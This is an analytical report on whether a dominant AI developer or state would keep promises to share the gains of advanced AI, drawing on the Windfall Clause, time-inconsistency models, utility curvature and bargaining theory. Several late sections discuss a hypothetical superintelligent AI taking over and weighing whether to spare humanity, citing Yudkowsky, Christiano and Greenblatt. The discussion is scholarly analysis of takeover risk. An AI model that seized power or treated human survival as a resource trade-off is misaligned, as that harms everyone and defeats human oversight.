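# Whether abundance would make an AI winner keep its promise to share

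## What an AI winner would be promising, and who could hold it to the promise

A sharing pledge is a promise by an AI developer or a government to pass on part of the gains from advanced artificial intelligence once those gains arrive. The United Nations' advisory body on AI and leading companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for this kind of sharing, as Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Such a pledge falls due only after its maker has succeeded, and if the success is large enough, there may no longer be anyone who can hold the maker to it. One reply is that this hardly matters, because the winner would be so rich that keeping its word would cost it almost nothing, and so it would pay without being forced to.

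### How somebody might win outright

Several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a small lead could compound. AI systems already help develop their successors, so the developer with the best systems may also improve them fastest.

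Market structure could have the same effect. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI services may tend towards a natural monopoly or a small oligopoly, because serving one more customer costs little and large networks attract more users. A general system can also apply what it learns in one line of business to another, which favours a firm that runs many lines and holds all their data. But they note that if skills transfer badly between fields, the result might be many separate monopolies rather than one dominant firm.

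The most extreme advantage a winner could have is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way indefinitely, using every available means. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will provide it, because a country would have to meet several demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear.

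A winner, in this report, is a company, state or small group with a lead in advanced AI so large that nobody else can force it to do anything. This extreme case may never occur, but it is the right one for testing the argument from abundance, because a developer that a court can compel to pay does not need to be willing.

### How courts, voters, rivals and customers lose their hold

A legally binding pledge depends on courts to enforce it, but O'Keefe and colleagues observe that any firm that owed large sums under one would be among the most powerful agents in the world. It might out-argue every legal challenge, find a loophole that nobody foresaw, or bribe or threaten lawmakers, judges and witnesses.

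Voters could tax the gains instead, but a tax is much harder to pass once the firm can spend its windfall fighting it. American competition law would also be of limited help, because a firm that gains a monopoly without anticompetitive conduct has not broken it. If the winner is a state, its citizens may not mind if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest think it unclear whether American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, particularly if doing so seemed to benefit the United States.

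States normally hold a promise-breaker to account in later dealings, by refusing the next treaty or imposing sanctions. This works only if the injured side still has something to withhold. Customers can likewise leave only while another supplier exists, and employees have leverage only while the firm needs their work. O'Keefe and colleagues count the scarcity of good AI researchers among the reasons a firm would want a reputation for generosity, but AI systems that could do the researchers' work would end that scarcity.

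Patell and Guest think an AI winner would still lose something by breaking its promise. A country that ruled as a tyrant would give up the standing it could have had as a source of prosperity, and it might regret that. But they judge this loss too small to make the promise believable by itself.

### Choosing twice

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when someone has good reason to make it but will later have good reason to break it. The standard treatment, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is about governments. In one of its examples, a government wants no houses on a flood plain and says it will build no dams to protect any. People know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build there, and the government then builds the dams. *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), the Nobel Prize's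 plain-language account of the same work, gives an example closer to an AI pledge, in which a government promises tax cuts to firms that invest and withdraws them after the firms have invested.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two periods. Let x₁ be what the public does in the first period and π₂ what the policymaker does in the second. People choose x₁ partly based on what they expect π₂ to be, so a planner who could fix all policy at the start would take the effect of π₂ on x₁ into account. A policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period ignores that effect, because x₁ has already happened. The two would choose the same π₂ only if the public's behaviour does not respond to it, or if the response makes no difference to the planner's goal. The problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker shares the public's aims and weighs the whole future at every step.

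For an AI developer the game runs as follows, with invented numbers.

1. The developer promises to hand over 5 units of whatever it wins, provided others cooperate. Engineers join it, investors fund it, and governments refrain from blocking or attacking it. Their cooperation raises its eventual winnings from 80 to 100.
2. The developer wins, holds the 100, and chooses again. If it pays it has 95. If it refuses it has 100. The extra 20 that cooperation brought is in its hands either way.

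A developer that cares only about its holdings refuses to share. If the others can foresee this, they withhold their cooperation, and the developer ends with 80 instead of 95 because it was free to break its promise. If they don't foresee it, they lose instead. The winner will share only if something such as conscience, care for others, honour or reputation matters more to it than the 5 units it would give up.

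Keeping an agreement to share can be much harder than making one. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which the United States and China have even chances of total victory. The victor would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values every tenfold gain equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split the total would guarantee each side 5,000, so both should sign. Once one side sees that it can take nearly everything, though, it has a self-interested reason to break the deal, and the damage to its reputation no longer deters it much. Waiting until the outcome is clear to make a deal does not help, because by then the leader has no reason to offer one.

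Even a sincere promise faces two further problems, because time passes between making it and keeping it. In what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a winner in a vastly larger economy, and good behaviour under constraint is weak evidence of how the winner would behave without it. In the type shift problem, the people in charge may change, or the same people may come to want different things as domination comes within reach.

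### The Windfall Clause

The most fully developed sharing pledge is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues drew up at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. A firm that signs it agrees to donate a rising share of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. An earlier, shorter version, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), defines a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. Firms have to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, because signing costs more as the windfall becomes more likely.

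The schedule works like income tax brackets. Its designers offer the rates as an illustration and expect a final version to differ.

| Yearly profits as a share of world output | Share owed of the profits in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. A firm whose profits equalled a tenth of world output would owe about 18% of them. Because the 50% rate applies only to the top slice of profits, a signatory always keeps more than half. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits were high enough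 that it would have owed anything.

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm that signs could gain goodwill among customers, recruit more easily, and lower the risk that governments will tax or seize its assets. All of these benefits begin on the day of signing, while the bill is remote and uncertain. On their figures, a firm with a 1% chance of that $5 trillion year in 2060, and of owing $488 billion then and every year afterwards, takes on an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. The pledge is cheap to sign because the firm will probably never have to honour it. The argument from abundance holds only if the pledge is still cheap when the $488 billion is due.

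The Clause is meant to be legally binding. The pledge is an ordinary contract if the body that distributes the money takes on duties in return. Even without such duties, American courts can enforce it under promissory estoppel, which holds people to promises on which others could reasonably be expected to rely. The small payments in the 1% bracket also have a legal purpose, because a firm that has been paying for years will struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns, at a hundred times their stake, was a precedent from the same period. Later modellers have treated the Clause as a move in a race between developers.

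To help with enforcement, the Clause's designers suggest choosing a jurisdiction with strong institutions and giving the distributors a stake in the firm, and even access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They add that such measures cannot wholly prevent a signatory from frustrating the Clause. The 2019 version concedes that the Clause alone probably cannot deal with a firm that deliberately flouts its commitments. When O'Keefe was asked in a talk that year what would happen if a company outgrew the law, he called it "an outstanding problem in AI governance" and did not expect the project to resolve it.

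### Four things a winner could promise

Clare and colleagues sort proposals for international sharing by whether they would share financial proceeds, access to AI systems, or the resources needed to develop AI. An AI winner could also promise to share control.

A winner could promise to share goods and income, including cash, dividends, medicines, housing and anything else people can consume or spend. The Windfall Clause is a promise of this kind. A winner could also promise access to AI services, letting others use its systems free or at a low price. It would still control those systems and could in principle switch the service off. Clare and colleagues warn that states at the frontier of AI may use such dependence to influence the countries they supply.

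The capability itself is the ability to build and run advanced AI independently, which requires computing power, data, trained staff, and knowledge of how to train the models. Recipients who have it depend less on the winner, but they may misuse it or become competitors.

A share of control is a say in what the winner and its systems do, through votes, seats or vetoes. Control here means the ability to decide outcomes against the wishes of others, and a person with a very large income can still lack it. The Windfall Clause deliberately leaves out control. Even if a signatory paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with proposals for a public fund that would buy into AI companies and give everyone voting rights they could not sell.

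These kinds of promise overlap, since a large enough income buys computing power and great wealth has usually bought some political influence. But a winner could fully keep a promise of the first kind and share nothing of the last, so a single verdict on "sharing" would hide important differences.

### What "self-enforcing" means here

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, by the economist Lester Telser (1980), describes agreements that no outside party enforces. Each side decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Either side can still punish the other by leaving, which ends the other's future gains from the agreement. An AI winner may need nothing that the other side could take away, so for a winner a self-enforcing promise has to be one it prefers to keep when the time comes,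 even though nobody can punish a breach.

When others can enforce a promise, its maker keeps it because refusing would be worse or impossible. Enforcement could come from courts, sanctions, or devices that a developer sets up before it wins. Forethought discusses AI systems built to carry out a deal even against the interests of whoever built them. Patell and Guest see serious obstacles to similar measures, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse certain requests, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no secret system exists. Such a device would be desirable because, if it worked, the winner's preferences wouldn't matter. For the same reason, it shouldn't count as evidence for the argument from abundance.

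"Likely to be kept" is an even weaker description. It is a forecast, which can rest, for example, on a fair chance that the courts still function and a fair chance that somebody decent is in charge. If seven in ten possible winners would pay, the promise is likely to be kept, even though the other three would prefer to break it.

Telser (2009), in a chapter also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should break his word when keeping it would harm his interest and "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". An AI winner plainly meets the second condition, since it already has the cooperation it made the promise to get. According to the argument from abundance, it would not meet the first, because keeping the promise would not harm its interest. The question is whether great wealth alone would make a winner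 prefer to keep its promise when nobody could punish a breach, and if so, for which of the four kinds of promise.

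## How the cost of a promise changes with wealth, and whether a small cost is a reason to pay

The more money a person has, the less each extra dollar matters to them. Losing a thousand dollars could ruin the year of someone who earns five thousand, while a billionaire would not notice. The argument from abundance applies the same reasoning to an AI winner richer than anyone has ever been. Giving away enough to transform everyone else's life might make almost no difference to the winner's own.

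### What 5% of a very large economy would buy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a world economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year, plus futuristic health care and entertainment. They think the case for such a payment would be stronger than for a basic income today, which would be far less generous, would take a larger share of output and might lead many people to stop working.

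Paying $40,000 to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would take $304 trillion a year. That would be 5% of world output if output reached $6,080 trillion, or $800,000 per person. In 2017 world output was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, and $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would have to become about 75 times as large by the first measure, or 48 times by the second. Bostrom and colleagues round this to a factor of 50 to 75.

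That is roughly six doublings. Over the past century output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about 200 years. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, argues that output could double every year or even every month once machines reach human-level intelligence. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person about $530. In the larger economy, the same share would give each person $40,000, and the remaining 95% would still be about 71 times the world's entire 2017 output.

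Their other example is closer to the position of an AI winner. Suppose a state became so rich that spending 0.1% of its output on foreign aid could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether a poor state gives 0.1% or nothing matters little, because neither achieves much. For the very rich state, that choice matters enormously, while the choice between 0.1%, 1% and 10% may matter much less.

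Both examples concern satiable values, meaning aims that a limited amount of resources satisfies almost fully. When resources are scarce, such an aim loses out to stronger ones if it is weakly held. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and slightly about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country grows richer, the price of kinder farming matters less, and she eventually bans factory farming. She would do so sooner if she cared more about animals, and never if she didn't care about them at all.

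They call the attitude that matters here "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a positive number that can be as small as you like. Today it may be more important to encourage greater altruism, but they argue that in a world of plenty the priority should be to keep altruism from falling to zero.

Scott Alexander gave a more playful version in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026). He addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" if they didn't get rich before AI made their work worthless. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. So Alexander wrote that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, the worst his readers could expect was to own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

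In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates that if the economy grows 100-fold, people with no savings will need only 1% of total wealth to stay as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, they will need 0.0001%. He expects them to get that much, because Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and many people getting rich from AI say they are interested in giving. But only the charity figure is a useful guide to what a winner would do, because governments force people to pay taxes and nobody could force a winner to share.

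### Why a cheap gift might still not arrive

Bostrom and colleagues argue that epsilon-magnanimity is desirable for several reasons. Many people alive today would prefer such a future, especially those who lack the money to meet their modest goals. A powerful actor who is unsure which moral views are correct could satisfy many of them at trivial cost. Anyone who wants to be generous, or at least "to not be a complete jerk", has reason to help bring about such a future.

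Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that a winner would actually give. They want a guaranteed floor well above zero, and there would be little need for a guarantee if great wealth reliably made its owners generous. In a footnote, they name two ways to secure the floor. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful actor could be epsilon-magnanimous. Once one actor has won outright, whether it shares depends on its own character.

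They also limit the idea to aims that meet little objection apart from their cost. Feeding people fits that description, but sharing control may not, because a winner could object to it no matter how little money it cost.

Bostrom and colleagues add that, because extra wealth is worth less to those who already have more, agreeing to share is attractive as insurance while nobody knows who will win. Once somebody has won, this reason no longer applies, and neither do the other reasons for signing early.

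Something else has to move the winner to pay. Let W be what the winner holds, p the payment it promised, and u(W) how much it values having W to spend on its own purposes. The direct cost of the promise is the satisfaction the winner gives up by paying:

direct cost = u(W) − u(W − p)

Against this stands the motive to keep, m, which is everything that weighs in favour of paying, from conscience to reputation, in the same units. The winner keeps its promise if the motive is at least as large as the cost:

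m ≥ u(W) − u(W − p)

Abundance can make the cost on the right-hand side of this condition very small, but it does not create a motive. If m is zero, the winner pays only if the payment costs nothing, and a payment always costs something to anyone who has another use for the money.

### Fixed sums and fixed shares

How quickly the cost falls depends on the shape of u and on what the winner promised. Paying everybody $40,000 a year is a fixed sum, whereas giving away 10% of one's wealth is a fixed share, so the amount owed grows in proportion to the winner's wealth.

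Economists describe the shape of u with a number called relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). When a person's wealth doubles, the value to them of one more dollar is divided by 2^γ. If γ is 0, that value stays the same, and the person has linear values. If γ is 1, it halves. This is the logarithmic case, u(W) = ln W, in which every doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction. If γ is 2, it falls to a quarter, and u(W) can be written as −1/W.

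Suppose a winner has promised to share either 1 unit of wealth or 10% of everything it holds. Both promises cost 1 unit when it holds 10 units. The table shows the direct cost of each as the winner grows richer.

| How the winner values wealth | Promise | Cost when it holds 10 | Cost when it holds 1,000 | Cost when it holds 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 1 unit | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
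| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 10% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Faster-diminishing (γ = 2) | 1 unit | 0.011 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Faster-diminishing (γ = 2) | 10% | 0.011 | 0.00011 | 0.0000011 |
| Linear (γ = 0) | 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear (γ = 0) | 10% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each way of valuing wealth has its own unit of satisfaction, so the logarithmic figures can't be meaningfully compared with the linear ones. The relevant comparison is within each row, from left to right.

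If someone values wealth logarithmically, giving up a tenth of it reduces its value to them by ln W − ln(0.9W) = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, at every level of wealth W. Losing a tenth of a galaxy is therefore as bad for them as losing a tenth of a house. Giving up the fixed sum causes a loss roughly proportional to 1/W, which shrinks towards zero as W grows.

With γ at 2, both promises cost the winner less as it grows richer, and the cost of the fixed sum falls much faster. With linear values, the fixed sum costs the same however rich the winner becomes, and the cost of the share grows in proportion to the winner's wealth.

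For this family of functions, the utility lost by giving away a fixed share of wealth W is proportional to W to the power 1 − γ. A pledge of a percentage therefore becomes easier to keep as wealth grows only if γ is greater than 1, while a pledge of a fixed sum becomes easier to keep for any γ above zero.

The same point holds for satiable values more generally. If satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, a sufficiently rich winner is just below it both before and after giving away a tenth, so the satisfaction it loses by keeping the pledge shrinks toward zero as its wealth grows. With logarithmic values, satisfaction has no ceiling. It keeps rising with wealth, though ever more slowly, and the loss from giving away a fixed percentage does not shrink.

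Suppose a winner with logarithmic values would sacrifice at most 0.2% of its wealth to keep its word, and it controls the entire economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine. Paying everyone $40,000 would take 5% of output, so it refuses. If the economy then grows another 50-fold, the same payments take only 0.1%, and it pays. Greater wealth has made the promise self-enforcing without improving the winner's character. But if the winner had promised 10% of output, it would refuse however large the economy became.

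Alexander's example doesn't distinguish between promising a fixed amount and promising a share of one's wealth. A donor with galaxies to spare would hardly miss a moon, but Amodei's pledge is a share, and a tenth of several galaxies is vastly more than a moon. A winner might well give people moons and still break the pledge.

A winner with logarithmic values would find the Windfall Clause even harder to keep, because the clause's rates rise with profits. If W is the firm's yearly profits, keeping the pledge lowers its utility by about 0.10 in the $5 trillion year described earlier. The loss rises to 0.20 if profits reach a tenth of world output, and would rise to 0.63 if they equaled all of it. With γ at 2, the loss would still shrink as profits grew from $5 trillion to a tenth of world output.

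A winner's motive to keep its promise can also grow with its wealth. A tenth of a larger fortune does more good, so a winner who cares about the recipients has more reason to hand it over. But a winner moved only by care will give as much as it wants to, which may be less than it promised. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes people who spend a fixed fraction of their resources on goods they value for moral reasons, however rich they are. People would behave this way if one part of them wanted private goods, another part wanted shared goods, and the two parts struck a bargain. Forethought thinks people generally do behave this way today, since donors who learn that a charity is far more effective than they believed rarely give a much larger share of their income.

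Suppose such a winner would freely give 1% at any level of wealth but has promised 10%. If both its private and its charitable satisfaction are logarithmic, giving 10% instead of 1% lowers its private satisfaction by 0.095 and adds 0.023 from the extra good the money does. Honour, reputation or some other motive has to make up the difference of 0.072, which is the same for a millionaire as for the owner of a galaxy. Abundance would therefore make this winner's voluntary gifts enormous but leave it no more willing to keep its promise.

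### Who might never have enough

Greater wealth does not make even a fixed sum cheaper for a winner with linear values. Some of the people most likely to hold such values are altruists. For example, someone has linear values if they think saving two million lives is exactly twice as good as saving one million, however many lives have already been saved.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out an optimistic argument. As people get richer, the value of an extra dollar usually falls quickly for their selfish wants, but slowly or not at all for their altruistic aims. Eventually they will prefer to spend it on others. So even a person with a weak preference for doing good would, with enough wealth, spend almost all of it on others.

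Forethought agrees that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever of their aims has the most slowly diminishing returns, but argues that this aim need not be altruistic. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000 copies. Others might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Forethought also notes that the share of their money people give away today has very little to do with how rich they are.

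An altruist also has theoretical reasons to hold linear values, which Forethought gives in its work on moral public goods. Under some standard technical assumptions, only a linear view lets people judge the good they can do here without first finding out how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the remote past. And even if the value of doing good levels off, one person's contribution is probably such a tiny part of all the good in the universe that the curve is almost straight over that stretch.

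A committed altruist might be less likely to keep the promise than a contented egoist. Money promised to people who already live comfortably could save or create lives elsewhere, and the good she gives up by paying them does not shrink as she grows richer. She will keep the promise if she thinks the recipients need the money most, or if she considers a promise binding even when breaking it would do more good.

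A worked example in the same article shows how somebody can care a little and still give nothing. Each person in it wants three things: basic goods such as food and shelter, simulations of themselves, and a shared good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. If they spend x dollars on basics and y on simulations, and g dollars go to the shared good, their satisfaction is

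√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

If one dictator held all the world's wealth, $100 trillion, it would spend $400 on basics and everything else on simulations. Each dollar of basics adds less than the one before, and after $400 another dollar adds less than the 0.025 that a dollar of simulations adds. The shared good would get nothing, because a dollar of simulations is always worth five billion times as much to the dictator as a dollar spent on the shared good. This would not change if the dictator were a million times richer or cared a million times more about the shared good.

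This dictator cares slightly about others, so epsilon-magnanimity has to mean more than caring slightly. The dictator must also value some sharing more than the best alternative use of the money. It could do so if the first dollars did exceptional good, as they might in relieving extreme poverty. The dictator would then pay until it valued sharing another dollar less than spending that dollar on simulations. That point does not move as the dictator gets richer, so wealth would still not be the reason it paid.

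If private wants have a limit, satisfying one person's takes less of a fortune than satisfying a million people's. A single winner may therefore spend more on others than a million uncoordinated owners of the same fortune would.

The desire for a longer life may be the most common route to linear values, because people may keep wanting more years after they have tired of bigger mansions. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario recommending what governments should do. In its epilogue, people own tradable claims to resources in space. Everyone is rich by present standards, but those who were rich before advanced AI end up with far more than the rest. A critic objected in July 2026 that this inequality would affect how long people lived, as well as how many luxuries they had. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, so their owner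 could keep a mind running for roughly a thousand times as long.

The critic was speaking for those with less, but the same reasoning applies to a winner deciding whether to give. Suppose its holdings would sustain it for a trillion years. Keeping a 10% pledge would shorten its life by 100 billion years, or by 200 billion if it were twice as rich. Giving up a moon that could have sustained it for another million years would shorten its life by a million years in either case.

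The argument depends on people caring as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. Few people seem to live that way now, though they have never had the option. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that patience might become more common once people expected to be around to enjoy the benefits. Even then, a winner could reasonably think that its trillionth year mattered less than its hundredth, which would make its values satiable again.

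Nobody can say how common linear values would be among people with this much wealth, since nobody has had it. They may be more common among winners than in the general population. Forethought points out that people who stop wanting more once they have enough are less willing to gamble for larger stakes, and so may end up controlling few resources. A race to build advanced AI could also favor people with linear values, because somebody satisfied with a modest fortune has less reason to enter it.

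### Seventy-seven dollars from Bernard Arnault

Even if sharing would take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources, the AI would still need a reason to share that outweighs the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues this against people who expect a superintelligent AI to leave humanity alone because the solar system is so large. He supposes that the AI wants to surround the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of that energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, and Yudkowsky says Arnault would not give you that much if you asked.

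Trade does not help either. Arnault may value your biscuit at more than $77, but he will not pay you that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, the AI would trade sunlight for humanity's labour only if it had no better use for the sunlight.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue only that a powerful mind will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He doesn't claim that Arnault never does any good. Arnault could spend $77 on something if he wanted to, but in Yudkowsky's view, whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune.

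He was writing about an AI that cares nothing for people, so the argument applies only partly to a human winner, but its logic carries over completely. A winner with no motive to keep its promise will break it, whether the cost is half its fortune or a billionth of it. We therefore can't conclude that a winner will pay just because it could easily afford to.

The assumption that the winner has no motive to share does not carry over. Most people who run companies or governments care somewhat about others, and a winner that made a pledge also has its word to consider. Arnault owes nothing to the stranger who asks him for $77.18. A fairer comparison would be someone he had promised $77.18 for help in building his fortune. He might still refuse to pay, but his refusal would no longer be certain.

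Yudkowsky's remark about the size of the fortune also fits small sums better than large ones. He points out that he could spend $77 on a Lego set himself, though he is far less rich than Arnault. But only an immensely rich winner could pay $304 trillion a year, and only one richer still could do so without much sacrifice. Wealth affects whether a winner pays when the motive is real but weak, since a winner with no motive will refuse at any level of wealth and one with a very strong motive would pay even at great cost.

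A commenter on Yudkowsky's post put Arnault's charitable donations at around $100 million, which is roughly 0.06% of his $170 billion and about a cent for each person on Earth. Anyone who predicted that he would give something to the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter replied that his gifts went to causes French elites usually favour, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame. Rich people often give, but they choose the recipients, and a sharing pledge is supposed to remove that choice. An AI winner could be generous by any ordinary standard and still give nothing to the people it promised to share with.

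### Whether a little care is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks even a tiny preference about people would have a large effect on how an AI treats them. He estimates that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of what the world produces in a year is about $100. People already sacrifice far more than that for the environment, for strangers, for gods they doubt exist and even for the good treatment of fictional characters. When an AI has so little to gain from killing people, he argues, its choice depends on whether it has any preference about them at all, for or against.

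In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to do so at perhaps 85%, counting both its own preferences and compensation from others who cared. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive would exist and suffice. In later comments on the post he is somewhat less optimistic, and puts the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%.

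These figures are guesses about AI systems that have seized power against their makers' wishes, and they cannot be applied to people. Human winners start with an advantage, since people plainly care about one another to some degree. But a sharing pledge would also cost much more to keep. Even 0.1% of output is a million times a billionth of it, and a motive strong enough to make a winner spare humanity's lives might be far too weak to make it pay humanity an income.

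Greenblatt's critics deny that caring slightly about something means giving it a small share of one's resources. One of them gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless another peach starts to lose its appeal or variety has a value of its own. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with humans in it and still find something better to do with every galaxy. The dictator in Forethought's example reasons the same way, with the shared good in place of the apple.

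Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which some people would devote a billionth of their resources to a cause even after discovering that they were far richer than they had thought. He added that a billionth could buy a great deal, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic objected that this only reflects the human tendency to neglect scale, which an advanced mind would be unlikely to share.

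That objection is much weaker against a human winner, who probably has the habit. Most people also hold several values and spend something on each, such as family, pleasure and strangers, without checking whether the last dollar in each category does equal good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who is unsure about ethics could make decisions using a "moral parliament", where each moral view has influence in proportion to how plausible it seems. A winner who did this would give a small but steady share to minor causes. Advice from very capable AI might make such a person more consistent, though, and that could mean spending everything on whatever they value most.

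A promise adds a different kind of motive. People who feel bound by their word don't usually ask, each time a payment is due, whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Because they promised, the pledge doesn't have to be the best use of the money for them to keep it. Experiments can test how strongly people feel bound when nobody is watching and the stakes are high.

### Many small claims on one fortune

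Yudkowsky also objects that a small cost is not enough reason to pay, even for a winner who gives freely. If Arnault handed out $77 at a time until he ran out of money, he would satisfy about 2.2 billion requests. People could ask him for far more than 2.2 billion things at that price, so any particular request would very probably still go unmet.

A commenter made a similar point against Greenblatt. An AI might care somewhat about humanity but at least as much about an almost endless number of other things. If it tried to give each of them a small fraction of its resources, humanity's share might be too small to keep humanity alive.

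The same difficulty applies to epsilon-magnanimity. Bostrom and colleagues hope that a tiny part of the total will be enough to satisfy a wide range of satiable values, and their examples include incomes for everyone, care for wild animals, artistic projects and community goods. A thousand such causes at 0.1% each would take everything. Somebody has to decide which causes count, and a winner that wanted to avoid paying for one could always say that others were equally deserving.

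A specific promise mostly avoids this problem. The $40,000 example already includes every human being, so no further recipients can add to the cost. The promise also distinguishes its recipients from everyone else who might have asked. A winner may owe money under several pledges, to its investors, staff and allies as well as to the public, but the number of pledges is limited, and the winner knew about the earlier ones when it made each new one.

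A pledge to "benefit everyone" gives much less protection. It specifies no amount, so the winner can count almost any gift as fulfilment. It also sets no date and no order of priority among the many worthy claims. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations rarely pursue tiny, cheap aims well when these are unrelated to their main work, because each one takes attention and effort to arrange. A winner might sincerely intend to share, find the cost trivial, and still never do so.

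## Bargaining models: sharing with people who could become rivals

So far, this report has treated what the winner hands over as the only cost of keeping its promise. But a payment also changes what its recipients can do. If they could use the payment to overthrow or catch up with the winner, giving away a thousandth of its income might put the rest at risk.

### A promise the recipients cannot make

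Wars destroy things, so there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that they can't trust each other to keep a deal, even when each knows exactly what the other wants.

Suppose a weak state is about to become strong. It would promise to keep its future demands modest if its neighbour left it alone now. But once it is strong, it will have no reason to keep that promise. The neighbour knows this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage.

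This example of Fearon's model uses invented numbers. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. Both value next year's benefit at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 10. The rising state would have a 20% chance of winning a war this year and a 60% chance from next year on. The winner takes the whole stream, and each side loses 1 by fighting.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 80% of 10, minus 1, which is 7.
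2. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is all of this year's benefit, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will demand 0.7 a year, because the other would rather accept 0.3 than fight. Those later years are worth 2.7 today, for a total of 3.7.

The declining state therefore attacks. Yet a permanent split giving it 0.75 a year would be worth 7.5 to it and 2.5 to the rising state, which can expect only 1 from a war this year. Both would accept that split if somebody could enforce it. In general, the declining state attacks if

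δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's benefit relative to this year's. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not fear a future attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

An AI winner would be in the declining state's position if it gave others something that made them more powerful. The recipients might sincerely promise never to use that power against the winner, but they couldn't bind themselves, or whoever governed them later, to keep the promise.

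Fearon also discusses bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides ended up in a war that both had wanted to avoid. The ability to build advanced AI is like those islands, because whoever receives it is in a better position to demand more.

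*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to the period before anyone has won. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. The other states fear the likely winner at that stage, but once it has won and is deciding whether to share, it has reason to fear them.

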